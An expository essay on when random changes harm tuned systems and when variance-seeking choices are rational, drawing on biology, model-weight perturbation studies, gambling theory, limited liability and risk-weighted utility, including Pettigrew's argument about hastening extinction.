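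Dufour and colleagues also averaged the weights of the selected versions into a single model. Its accuracy on the same problems was 62.0%, slightly below the original's. This is weaker evidence against the selected changes than it seems, because averaging 50 independent random changes mostly cancels them out.

A more direct check is to test the selected versions individually on new questions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) did this with 18 models in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. They made 300 random versions of each model, kept the 20 that scored highest on one set of GSM8K problems, and tested those on another set. On average, only 20% of the selected versions still beat the original, and for six of the models none did. Picking the highest of 300 noisy scores favours lucky versions as well as better ones.

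Gröger and colleagues then examined why random search succeeds only in some cases. They trained models to show nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language, by adding a learned adjustment to the model's internal signals. They varied the size and direction of each adjustment to measure its tolerance, meaning how far off it could be before the model lost half the benefit. A separate random search over the weights found no lasting improvement in the quarter of cases with the narrowest tolerances, but succeeded in 17% of those with the widest.

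### One random change and many

In most of these systems, a large share of single random changes made no measurable difference, and only a small minority helped. The evidence that helpful changes become rarer as a system becomes better tuned is strongest for bacteria and viruses. The software result and the curve-fitting experiment suggest the same, but they are much smaller tests.

Many random changes are neutral, which makes a single change less dangerous than Fisher's geometry suggests but gives much less protection against many changes at once. If 20% of insertions harm a bacterium and their effects are independent, ten random insertions will all be harmless only about 11% of the time. If 36.8% of edits leave a program working, five independent edits will do so only 0.7% of the time. These figures are rough because real changes interact. Schulte and colleagues produced working versions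 of a short sorting program that were 250 random edits away from the original, but only by testing after every edit and discarding the failures.

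## What must be true for the fragility argument to hold?

Many changes to bacteria, viruses and programs are neutral, which shows that some assumptions of Fisher's model do not hold in real systems. Six assumptions matter most when applying the fragility argument to a new case.

### The present settings are good

A random change is likely to make an outcome worse only if the outcome is good to begin with, and good settings need an explanation. If all five dials on a machine are near their correct marks, someone almost certainly set them, because random spins would almost never put them there. Natural selection, design, and trial and error can all tune settings in this way. Without tuning, the settings could still be good by luck, but there is no reason to expect it.

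The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) turned this point into a test in *The Reversal Test*. They ask anyone who believes that raising a parameter would have bad consequences overall whether lowering it would also be bad. Answering yes implies that the present value is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction makes things worse. Few values of a continuous parameter are local optima, so this view needs a justification. If the person has none, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the current one.

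Their main example is human intelligence. Many people think a medically safe way to raise it would do more harm than good, and most of them would also oppose lowering it. As evidence that the bias is common, Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one of which had much more reliable service. Both groups chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% preferred their own unreliable service and 5.8% preferred the reliable one.

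Bostrom and Ord consider several ways to meet the challenge. One is adaptation. The ratio of heart size to body size, for example, is probably close to its best value, because natural selection would have removed worse ones. Another is the cost of transition, as with the United States and the metric system. A third is risk. If the possible gains are small and the possible losses large, it may be wise to leave the parameter alone. Bostrom and Ord reply that transition costs arise once while benefits can be permanent, and that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Only adaptation supports the assumption that the present settings are good, because the other two are reasons to leave a parameter alone even if a better value exists.

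Bostrom and Ord add a thought experiment to address cost and risk. A chemical in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset it. Surely people should accept the therapy. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, and intelligence will rise above its old level unless someone intervenes. Hardly anyone would poison the water again to prevent this. But leaving the water clean has the same result as enhancing intelligence where there was never any poison. If cost and risk were decisive objections to enhancement, they should also count in favour of poisoning the water. Bostrom and Ord therefore conclude that enhancement would probably be good even where there was never any poison.

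Other philosophers think the test proves less than this. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they missed one way of passing it. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, treats the test as fallible evidence and argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational, because a valuable thing that already exists can be worth preserving. When Coca-Cola replaced its drink in 1985 with one that had done much better in blind tastings, customers objected to losing the old drink, not to the new one's taste. Valuing what already exists may be a good reason to keep it, but it does not make random changes more likely to make the thing work worse, so it cannot support the fragility argument.

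The fragility argument can also hold when the present settings are not at a local optimum. If a dial is 5 degrees from its best setting, turning it 1 degree the right way improves it, but a random turn of more than 10 degrees always makes it worse. A defender of the present settings can therefore admit that some small change would help and still oppose large random ones. Bostrom and Ord say that the test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum.

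Adaptation is the defence that bears on the fragility argument, so it matters how far to trust the process that did the adapting. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) address this for the human body in *The Wisdom of Nature* by asking, before they accept a proposed enhancement, why evolution has not already produced it.

A good answer may be that conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy, a demand that was hard to meet when food was scarce but matters little now. Another possible answer is that evolution favours whatever spreads genes, which is not always what people value. A drug that made people more compassionate might have lowered their reproductive success on the savannah but might be good for society today.

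Evolution may also have been unable to reach a better design. It cannot make a titanium skeleton, and it can get stuck at a local optimum. People might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection may work against shrinking it. Selection can also be slow. A recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of the population to 50%, or about 230,000 years in humans.

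If there is no such answer, Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution, because the change probably has an important effect that nobody has understood. Drugs that reduce the need for sleep are an example. If sleep only saved energy, cheap food would explain why people can now do with less of it, but sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly. The same questions apply to a machine. If the fitter set the dials for a cold workshop, or for speed when the new owner wants quality, careful tuning in the past is weaker evidence that the settings are good now.

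### Many independent directions matter

The chance that a random change helps falls as the number of independent directions rises, but a system can have many parameters and few directions that matter. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) examined 17 published models of processes such as metabolism and the daily rhythm of cells, with parameter counts from about ten to more than two hundred. They calculated how much each model's behaviour changed when they moved different combinations of its parameters slightly from their published values.

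Every model was highly sensitive to a few parameter combinations, which the team called stiff, and barely affected by many others, which they called sloppy. In nearly all models, producing the same change in behaviour took a parameter change over 1,000 times as large in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest.

Good settings can be much less rare than the number of parameters suggests if only a few combinations of parameters matter. *Sloppiness, robustness and evolvability in systems biology* (Daniels, Chen and colleagues, 2008) discusses a 48-parameter model of the genes that lay out the segments of a fruit fly embryo. About one in 200 random settings produced the right pattern. If all 48 parameters mattered equally and independently, each would need a surprisingly high 90% chance of landing on an acceptable value. But if only five combinations matter, a 35% chance for each is enough,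 since 0.35⁵ is about one in 190.

Biologists call the number of directions that effectively matter the effective dimension. *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks* estimates it by measuring how much each direction contributes to the variation that mutations cause:

effective dimension = P / (1 + CV²)

where P is the number of directions and CV is the standard deviation of their contributions divided by the mean. If 100 directions contribute equally, CV is zero and the effective dimension is 100. If five contribute equally and the other 95 contribute nothing, it is 5. In the models that Gutenkunst and colleagues examined, sensitivities were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. By this formula, a system with 48 parameters whose sensitivities are spread evenly over a millionfold range has an effective dimension of about 7.

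There is some evidence of the same thing in living organisms. Martin and Lenormand (2006), in *A General Multivariate Extension of Fisher's Geometrical Model*, let traits interact in arbitrary ways and found that mutations then had the effects expected with far fewer independent traits. They compared the model with data from several species, using the number of genes as a rough measure of complexity. Mutations tended to be more harmful in more complex organisms, as Fisher's model predicts, but the shape of the distribution of effects differed little between *E. coli* and fruit flies. They concluded that complexity may be a disadvantage, though a much smaller one than earlier theory suggested.

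A low effective dimension gives less protection than it seems to, because each stiff direction usually involves many parameters. An owner who changes one parameter therefore cannot assume that it is unimportant. Gutenkunst and colleagues studied a prediction that depended on 24 parameters in a model of how cells respond to growth factors. They fixed 23 parameters precisely and let the remaining one vary over a thousandfold range. For about 18 of the 24 parameters, this made the predictions vary so much that they were probably useless.

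Which directions matter also depends on the size of the change. In the approximation that Daniels and colleagues use, a direction reduces the share of good settings only if its sensitivity is above a critical level, which is inversely proportional to the square of the size of the change. Doubling the change cuts this level to a quarter. In the 48-parameter example above, about five more directions would then start to matter. A system that survives small disturbances may therefore have more ways to fail under large ones.

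### A change disturbs everything at once

Fisher's model assumes universal pleiotropy, meaning that every mutation can affect every trait (pleiotropy is one gene's effect on several traits). Real genes seem to affect far fewer traits. Wang, Liao and Zhang (2010), in *Genomic patterns of pleiotropy and the evolution of complexity*, found that for most genes, deletion appreciably alters only a minute share of the traits. They also found strong modularity, meaning that groups of genes tend to affect particular groups of traits.

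An organism can therefore have many traits without each mutation disturbing them all, so Wagner and Zhang (2011) suggest in *The pleiotropic structure of the genotype–phenotype map* that Orr's "cost of complexity" is really a "cost of pleiotropy".

However, modularity may not weaken the fragility argument by much. *Modularity and the cost of complexity* (Welch and Waxman, 2003) tests several changes to Fisher's model that might reduce this cost, including letting mutations affect only some of the traits. The changes reduced it only "to a limited extent".

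One reason this can happen is that confining a change to one module makes it safer only if the change also becomes smaller in total. On the machine with 100 dials, each 10 degrees off, a random turn of about 5 degrees per dial helped only 0.6% of the time. A change that turns only the ten dials in one module, still by about 5 degrees each, helps about 23% of the time. But if the change has the same total length as the 100-dial change, it turns each of the ten dials by about 16 degrees, and its chance of helping is again about 0.6% or lower.

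Wang and colleagues found a related pattern in real genes, where those that affect more traits also tend to have a larger effect on each one. This can help an organism as well as harm it. Jones explains in *On the origin of complexity* that helpful mutations are still rarer in complex organisms, but those that do occur can bring a larger gain and are more likely to spread. Wang and colleagues calculated that adaptation should be fastest in organisms of intermediate complexity, whereas Orr's result implies that it should be fastest in the simplest.

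It is hard to measure how modular organisms are. Paaby and Rockman (2013) warn in *The many faces of pleiotropy* that researchers mean different things by "pleiotropy", which makes their results difficult to interpret. A gene that seems to affect two traits out of a hundred might turn out to affect more if researchers measured other traits or could detect smaller effects.

Whether a disturbance stays in one module also depends on its cause. Replacing one gear in a machine may disturb only the parts around it, but driving the machine over a rough road shakes every part at once. Evidence that single-gene deletions have narrow effects therefore gives little reason to expect an upheaval of the whole system to stay contained.

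### There is one narrow target

Fisher's model has a single peak, but a real system can have several, as well as a long ridge of good settings along which a change in one parameter compensates for a change in another.

A gas burner has such a ridge. It needs about ten volumes of air for each volume of gas. Raising the gas alone makes the flame smoke, and lowering it alone weakens the flame. The present gas setting therefore seems best, and the owner could give a good explanation of why changing it either way is bad. But raising the gas and air together would give a hotter burner that still burns cleanly. A parameter can be at its best value given the others while the whole system is far from its best.

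Physicists face this problem when they ask how finely tuned the constants of nature are for life, a question the astrophysicist Fred Adams reviewed in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in Our Universe — and Others* (2019). They commonly vary one constant and hold the rest fixed, which can make the range of values that allow life look smaller than it is. For example, dark energy makes the expansion of space accelerate. If there were far more of it and the other constants were unchanged, matter would thin out before gravity could gather it into galaxies.

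But that limit depends on how uneven the early universe was. If the ripples in density were larger, galaxies would form sooner, while matter was still dense. The greatest density of dark energy that still allows galaxies rises with roughly the cube of the ripples' size, so ripples ten times as large would allow about a thousand times as much dark energy. This compensation is limited because larger ripples also produce denser galaxies, where passing stars are more likely to disrupt the orbits of planets. Adams finds that workable universes exist over a range of values, and that in universes with very different constants, unfamiliar processes could supply the energy that life needs.

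Varying one parameter at a time can make the target seem much smaller than it is. Suppose there are two parameters and the good settings form an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide, lying diagonally to the two axes. Someone who varies each parameter alone will find two narrow windows and, if they take these as the dimensions of the target, underestimate its area by a factor of about five. If the ellipse is 1,000 times as long as it is wide, the factor is about 500.

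Gutenkunst and colleagues made this comparison for their 17 models. They calculated how far each parameter could move while the others stayed fixed, and how far it could move if the others could change to compensate. The two distances were similar for very few parameters. An earlier team had fitted all 48 parameters of the growth-factor model to experimental data together. The fit left each parameter uncertain by a factor of more than 50, but the model still made precise predictions because errors in one parameter made up for errors in others. Experiments confirmed some of those predictions.

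Compensation can keep a system steady even when every parameter shifts. Certain bacteria have a chemical clock that keeps time between 25 and 35 °C, although warmth speeds up chemical reactions. Daniels and colleagues studied a model of part of this clock. The model has 18 reaction rates, and each roughly doubles over that temperature range. They found settings that kept the overall behaviour nearly the same throughout the range, which was possible because only a few combinations of the model's many parameters need to be right.

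The clock's rates, though, respond to temperature in a coordinated way, whereas a blind change is uncoordinated. If someone turns the gas and air valves at random, the two are unlikely to move in the right proportion, and the flame usually gets worse. A ridge of good settings therefore weakens the rarity version of the fragility argument more than the peak version. It makes good settings easier to find by choosing every parameter afresh at random, but a system on the ridge may still tolerate little change across it. A ridge is most useful to people who know which combinations of settings lie along it.

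### The parameters multiply instead of adding

In the five-dial machine, one bad dial is enough to spoil the work of four good ones. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks, and each worker has a quality q, the share of the product's value that on average survives that worker's task. Output is proportional to

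q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

With ten tasks, a firm whose workers all have a quality of 0.99 keeps 90% of the product's potential value, and one whose workers all have a quality of 0.9 keeps 35%. Hiring more people of the same quality for a task does not make up for the shortfall. A small improvement in one worker is worth more than twice as much in the better firm, because its effect is multiplied by the qualities of all the other workers. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together, and why modest differences in skill can accompany very large differences in wages between countries.

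When strengths are added together, the same weakness does much less damage. A decathlete's score is the sum of the points from ten events, so an athlete who scores nothing in the pole vault loses roughly a tenth of a typical total and can win some of it back by running faster.

*No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay that the philosopher William MacAskill co-wrote for the research organisation Forethought, applies the multiplicative view to the long-run future. It argues that a future that achieves most of its potential value would be hard to reach even if humanity survives and becomes rich, because a single serious moral mistake, such as a wrong view about which beings matter, could lose most of that value. One of its models treats the value of the future as a product of several factors.

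The result depends heavily on whether the factors are multiplied or added. Suppose five independent factors are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that their product exceeds one half is about one in 1,300, compared with 50% for their average.

Whether a sum or a product is more realistic depends on how far a mistake spreads. If societies make different mistakes, losses in one leave the others intact, and the total value is closer to a sum. If they all make the same mistake, it reduces the value of everything else, as in a product. In either case, *No Easy Eutopia* makes a rarity argument, that few possible futures are close to the best one. Even if this is correct, it does not follow that the present world is close to such a future or that a random change today would make matters worse.

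Multiplication also doesn't by itself make random changes harmful on average. If an outcome is the product of 100 factors, each equal to 0.8, and a random change raises or lowers each factor by 0.1, independently and with equal probability, the product falls about three times in four. But its average stays the same, because the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages. The gains are rarer than the losses but large enough to balance them. For the average to fall, the factors must get worse on average, as they do when each is already so well tuned that it has more room to fall than to rise.

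### The change is random

Everything so far concerns blind changes. But people who propose a reform or repair usually believe they know something about what will help, and in a system with many parameters, a little knowledge makes a change much more likely to succeed.

Suppose each of the 100 dials is again 10 degrees off, and a mechanic turns every dial by exactly 5 degrees. A dial ends up 5 degrees off if he turns it the right way and 15 degrees off if he turns it the wrong way, so the total squared distance falls if at least 63 turns are in the right direction. A mechanic who guesses blindly gets that many right only 0.6% of the time. If he instead has a 60% chance of being right about each dial, independently, he improves the machine about 30% of the time, and with a 70% chance he improves it about 95% of the time. The fragility argument is therefore very strong against blind change,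 but it can fail even when the mechanic turns three dials in ten the wrong way.

Foresight can also produce traits that blind change is unlikely to. Bostrom and Ord point out that some traits are useful only when fully developed and harmful at every earlier stage, so evolution would need an improbable coincidence of mutations to produce them. A genetic engineer can "think backward" from the goal to the changes it requires and make them all together.

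But people often know less than they think. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a claim that medicine did more harm than good until about 1900, although doctors were trying to help and had theories about how. Even recently, health authorities have promoted drugs and diets that later turned out to be harmful, in many cases after large clinical trials.

A theory also tends to be right or wrong about many parameters together. The mechanic with a 70% chance of being right about each dial succeeds so often because independent errors largely cancel out. If the mechanic instead relies on a diagram with a 70% chance of being right about every dial and a 30% chance of being wrong about all of them, each turn is as likely to be right as before, but the machine improves only 70% of the time. The other 30% of the time, every dial ends up 15 degrees off.

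## When is it rational to prefer the more variable option?

Whether the owner should let the mechanic follow his diagram depends on both the 70% chance that it is right and how much the machine would gain if it is right or lose if it is wrong. The shape of the value curve determines those gains and losses.

### Where spread raises the average

The basic result about spread and value is Jensen's inequality, named after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen. Suppose a fair coin decides between two results, and we mark both on a graph of the value curve. The average value of the coin flip is the height of the midpoint of the straight line between the two marks. The value of getting the average result for certain is the height of the curve at the same place. A concave curve lies above the line, so the certain result is worth more. A convex curve lies below it, so the coin flip is worth more.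 Jensen's inequality extends this to any uncertain result X:

average of u(X) ≤ u(average of X) if u is concave

average of u(X) ≥ u(average of X) if u is convex

Suppose an owner must choose between a firm that guarantees 40 units a day and one whose design is equally likely to yield 80 or nothing. If every unit is worth the same, the two offers are worth the same on average. If value rises with the square root of output, the certain 40 units are worth 6.3 and the gamble is worth 4.5 on average. If value rises with the square of output, the certain 40 units are worth 1,600 and the gamble is worth 3,200 on average.

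Most choices are between two uncertain options, not between a gamble and a certainty. Rothschild and Stiglitz used Jensen's inequality to cover these too. They treated the more variable option as the less variable one plus noise that averages zero, whatever the less variable option yields. The noise is therefore a fair bet from each possible outcome of the less variable option. On a concave curve, a fair bet lowers the average value from every starting point, so the noise lowers the overall average. On a convex curve, the noise raises it.

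For a small gamble with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the effect of spread is roughly

average of u(X) ≈ u(μ) + ½u″(μ)σ²

where u″(μ) measures how sharply the curve bends at μ. It is positive where the curve is convex and negative where it is concave. Doubling the standard deviation therefore quadruples the gain or loss from spread, and on a nearly straight stretch of the curve a small gamble makes little difference either way.

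### A level to reach

A threshold gives a value curve that is flat, jumps at one point, and is flat again. It is neither convex nor concave, so Jensen's inequality does not settle whether spread helps. But if the result follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and anything from T upwards counts as success, there is an exact answer:

chance of success = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

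The fraction is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome must exceed its mean to succeed. When μ is below T, a larger σ makes this number smaller and success more likely. When μ is above T, the outcome fails only if it falls more than μ − T below its mean, and a larger σ makes that more likely.

| Mean result | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units below the threshold | 0.00003% | 0.6% | 11% |
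| 1 unit below | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 unit above | 84% | 69% | 60% |

Someone whose mean is one unit short of the target can benefit from more spread even if it lowers the mean. If doubling σ from 1 to 2 also lowers the mean by one unit, the mean is then two units short, which is still one standard deviation, so the chance of success stays at 16%. Doubling the spread therefore improves the chance of success if it lowers the mean by less than one unit. For someone five units short, the limit is five units. A strategy that makes a team lose by more on average can therefore be the right one for a much weaker team.

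However, spread alone never lifts the chance of success above 50% in this model. To do better, the chooser has to raise the mean.

The rule also depends on the bell shape of the distribution. An earlier example compared option A, which pays $10 with probability 0.9 and otherwise nothing, with option B, which pays $5 or $13 with equal probability. Both average $9. If a person needs $10, both options fall short on average, but A succeeds 90% of the time and B, which has the larger variance, only 50%. Adding noise to A, such as a $1 bet on a fair coin, also lowers the chance of ending with at least $10, in this case to 45%.

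No option that averages 9 and never pays less than zero can be more likely than A to pay at least 10. If it pays at least 10 with probability p, those payments alone contribute at least 10p to the average, so p cannot exceed 0.9. The best gamble for reaching a threshold pays exactly the threshold or nothing, because payments below the threshold and any excess above it are wasted.

### When the threshold is soft

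In many contests, extra strength raises the chance of success gradually. A common model is the logistic curve,

chance of success = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x is the contestant's advantage, and a negative x means a disadvantage. This S-shaped curve is convex where the chance of success is below 50% and concave where it is above.

Suppose a team has a 10% chance of winning and can try a tactic that is equally likely to raise or lower x by 1. If it works, the chance of winning rises to 23%, and if it fails, the chance falls to 4%. The average is 13.6%, so the team should try it. The tactic would still be worth trying if it also lowered x by 1/3 whether or not it worked. For a team with a 90% chance of winning, the same tactic lowers the average chance to 86.4%.

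A team with less than a 50% chance of winning gains from any symmetrical gamble of this kind, but not from every gamble. For example, a team with a 40% chance might take a gamble that adds 9 to x one time in ten and subtracts 1 the other nine times, so that the average change is zero. If the gamble succeeds, the team is almost certain to win, but an increase of 5 would have been enough for that, so much of the gain is wasted. The team's overall chance of winning falls from 40% to 28%.

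### One large bet or many small ones

People who are behind can often choose between one big gamble and a series of small steps. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this choice for a gambler who must reach a target sum and can only do so by betting in a casino. Shepp (2009) explains the problem with a story in which the mafia will kill the gambler unless he repays a debt in full, so a smaller sum is useless to him.

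Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, compares two strategies. In timid play the gambler stakes $1 each time. In bold play the gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. If each bet wins with probability p and loses with probability q, a timid gambler who starts with x dollars reaches a dollars with probability

((q/p)ˣ − 1) / ((q/p)ᵃ − 1)

provided the game is not exactly fair. In a fair game the probability is simply x/a.

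Suppose the gambler has $100 and needs $200. On an American roulette wheel, 18 of the 38 pockets are red, so an even-money bet on red wins 47.4% of the time. The formula also covers larger fixed stakes, if we count the money in units of the stake:

| Stake per bet | 47.4% chance of winning each bet | 50% | 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.003% | 50% | 98% |
| $10 | 26% | 50% | 60% |
| $25 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
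| $100 | 47.4% | 50% | 51% |

At roulette, the casino keeps an average of about 5.3 cents of every dollar staked. The gambler who stakes $100 on one large bet loses $5.26 on average. The timid gambler makes about 1,900 bets on average before the game ends, enough to lose almost the whole $100 to the casino's share. When each bet has a 51% chance of winning, the gambler gains two cents per dollar staked on average, and over a long series of bets those gains build up while good and bad luck largely cancel out.

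Siegrist proves that no strategy beats bold play when the bets are unfavourable. The proof uses the fact that a strategy is optimal if changing a single bet and then returning to the strategy never improves the gambler's chances, whatever their current fortune. Timid play also meets this condition when the bets are favourable and the casino sets a minimum stake. Without a minimum, a gambler with favourable bets can get as close to certain success as they like by making the bets small enough.

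The gambler is $100 short in every column of the table, so being behind justifies a bold gamble only if the slow route is also unfavourable. A company that is behind a rival but gaining a little ground each month is like the gambler with a 51% chance, and a desperate gamble would waste its good prospects.

A deadline can change this. If the casino closes after 100 spins, a gambler who stakes $1 a time reaches $200 only by winning every spin, and a single large bet is much better even at 51%. For a slow route, the threshold formula should therefore use the mean result the route would reach by the deadline, not today's position.

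Even in an unfavourable game, the gambler need not always choose the widest spread. Suppose the gambler has $125 and needs $200. Bold play first bets $75. Siegrist describes another strategy that first bets $25 and keeps $100 in reserve for a final large bet if the smaller ones fail. At roulette, both succeed 59% of the time. Infinitely many strategies do equally well, and some last much longer than bold play.

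When the house limits the size of bets, bold play up to that limit remains best if the limit is the target divided by a whole number. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth showed in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* (1972) that it is not necessarily best for some other limits.

The opponent may also be able to choose the amount of variance. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* studies games in which two players stake money against each other. It finds an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, in which the underdog seeks variance by betting boldly and the favourite limits it by betting timidly.

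### How bad failure can get

In Shepp's story, falling short by $1 has the same consequence as falling short by the whole debt. This limits the gambler's downside, and bold play makes sense because a gambler who does nothing will face that consequence anyway.

Many failing systems can still get much worse. A company that loses a little money each month can go bankrupt, and a machine that produces nothing can catch fire during a careless repair. Every loss has a limit, but the limit protects the gambler only if the worst outcome is not much worse than the result of refusing the gamble.

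In the threshold example, when the mean is one unit short, doubling σ from 1 to 2 raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points. It also raises the chance of a result at least three units below the mean from 0.1% to 6.7%. If such a result is a catastrophe, the gamble raises expected utility only when the loss from catastrophe is less than about 2.3 times the gain from success, both measured relative to ordinary failure.

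If the catastrophe is ten times as far below, the gamble is a clear mistake, even though the chooser is losing and the gamble nearly doubles the chance of winning. Someone who looks only at the chance of success will miss this.

### When someone else bears the loss

A floor can also exist because someone else bears the losses below it. Under limited liability, for example, a company's owners can lose what they have invested but are not legally required to pay its remaining debts.

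Suppose a company owes 100 and can choose one of two projects. The safe one pays 110 for certain. The risky one pays 200 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The average results are:

| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Creditors | 100 | 40 |
| Owners | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 110 | 80 |

The risky project destroys 30 of value on average, but the owners gain 30 by choosing it because the creditors lose 60. Jensen and Meckling (1976) showed that, in general, the owners' gain equals the amount transferred to them from the creditors minus the fall in the company's total value. They compare such an owner to someone who plays poker with borrowed money and can lose only a very small stake.

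The same result follows from the shape of the value curves. The owners receive nothing until the debt is paid and everything after that, so their curve is flat and then rises, making it convex. The creditors' curve rises until the debt is paid and is then flat, so it is concave. Greater spread therefore helps the owners and hurts the creditors, even when everyone values each extra dollar the same.

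Creditors who expect the owners to choose the risky project can protect themselves by paying only 40 for the company's promise to repay 100, ignoring interest. The owners then bear the loss. According to Jensen and Meckling, owners therefore have a reason to accept contract terms that restrict their choices, or to pay for independent audits. But no contract can cover every decision a manager might make, and people who never agreed to bear the risk, such as neighbours of a dangerous factory, are not lenders and so cannot protect themselves by lending less.

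A gamble under limited liability can thus be rational for the person who takes it and bad overall. When a leader, manager or owner defends a gamble by saying there is nothing left to lose, that may be true only for them. But people don't always act on an incentive to gamble. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz found in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* that distressed banks took steps to reduce their risk.

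### Caution about risk itself

Expected utility theory can explain why a person refuses a fair bet on some good only by saying that each extra unit is worth less to that person than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two coffee drinkers to show why this seems wrong. One cannot tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys every cup equally but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very valuable upside. Both prefer one cup to a coin flip between none and two, so expected utility theory has to represent both with the same kind of concave utility curve.

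Some common preferences do not fit any utility curve. The economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a 10% chance of $5 million and an 11% chance of $1 million. Most people prefer the chance of $5 million. He also asked them to choose between $1 million for certain and a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most prefer the certain million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that 0.1 × u($5 million) is greater than 0.11 × u($1 million), and the second implies the reverse.

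The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows both choices. It adds a risk function, r, which turns the probability of doing at least a certain amount better into a weight. For an option with only two possible results, the formula is

risk-weighted value = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

where p is the probability of the better result. The chooser starts from the worst that can happen and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p). With more than two results, each further step up adds another term of the same form, weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that far. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, such as p², the chooser is risk-averse and gives less weight to improvements that are unlikely. If r is concave, such as √p, the chooser is drawn to risk.

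Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher who gets equal pleasure from every new species. One nature reserve is certain to offer 49 new species, and another offers 100 or none with equal probability. The uncertain reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49, but it seems reasonable to prefer the certain one. With r(p) = p², the uncertain reserve is worth 25 species. With r(p) = √p, it is worth about 71, so a risk-seeking person could prefer the more variable option even though the value curve is a straight line.

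These attitudes don't change which option is best when all that matters is reaching a threshold. If success is worth 1 and every kind of failure is worth 0, the risk-weighted value of an option is r(p), where p is its chance of success. Since r(p) rises with p, the option with the highest chance of success ranks first, however cautious the chooser is. In Shepp's example of a gambler in debt to the mafia, even a very risk-averse gambler should therefore bet boldly.

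But they matter a great deal when an outcome worse than ordinary failure is possible. In the catastrophe example, doubling the spread was worthwhile for an expected utility maximiser as long as the utility gap between catastrophe and ordinary failure was less than 2.3 times the gap between ordinary failure and success. With r(p) = p¹·⁵, the limit drops to about 1.1, and with r(p) = p² to about 0.55. A moderately cautious person and a risk-neutral one can therefore agree on all the probabilities and utilities and still disagree about whether to take the gamble.

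People disagree about whether such caution is rational. One objection is that it can make people abandon their own plans. Suppose a game has an 89% chance of ending with nothing and an 11% chance of reaching a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Before the game starts, planning to gamble gives a 10% chance of $5 million, and planning to take the certain million gives an 11% chance of $1 million. A person with the usual Allais preferences would plan to gamble. Once they reach the choice, they may well want the certain million instead, though nothing unexpected has happened. Critics also object that these theories can lead people to turn down free information.

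### A cautious argument for extinction

Pettigrew applies risk-weighted theory to the gamble on humanity's survival. He challenges longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are ensuring that humanity has a long future and improving the lives in it. Longtermists usually argue that this work has the greatest expected value.

Pettigrew imagines a donor who can support a charity that lowers the risk of extinction, support one that works towards a painless end to humanity, or do nothing. Either charity would change the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. There are four possible futures, and their value is measured in years of extremely happy human life. The last column gives the weight that each receives if r(p) = p¹·⁵:

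| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

By ordinary expected utility, preventing extinction is clearly best. The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, and the donation is worth about a billion years of very happy life. But the risk function divides the weight of the unlikely best result by about 300 and raises the weight of the worst by half, so the miserable future counts almost five times as much as the happy one. Lowering the risk of extinction makes both futures more likely in the same proportion, so under this weighting it does more harm than good. The charity that hastens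 extinction comes out best for this donor, because extinction is safer than survival, which has much more variable outcomes.

The caution involved is that of a birdwatcher who would accept a guaranteed 35 species in place of an even chance of 100, which is not extreme. Pettigrew finds that the ranking holds under large changes in the assumed risk of extinction. But with the same risk function, it reverses if the long happy future is a few times as valuable as the table assumes, or if each charity also spends enough of the money on improving any future that does occur. For a more risk-averse donor, these changes would have to be larger to reverse the ranking.

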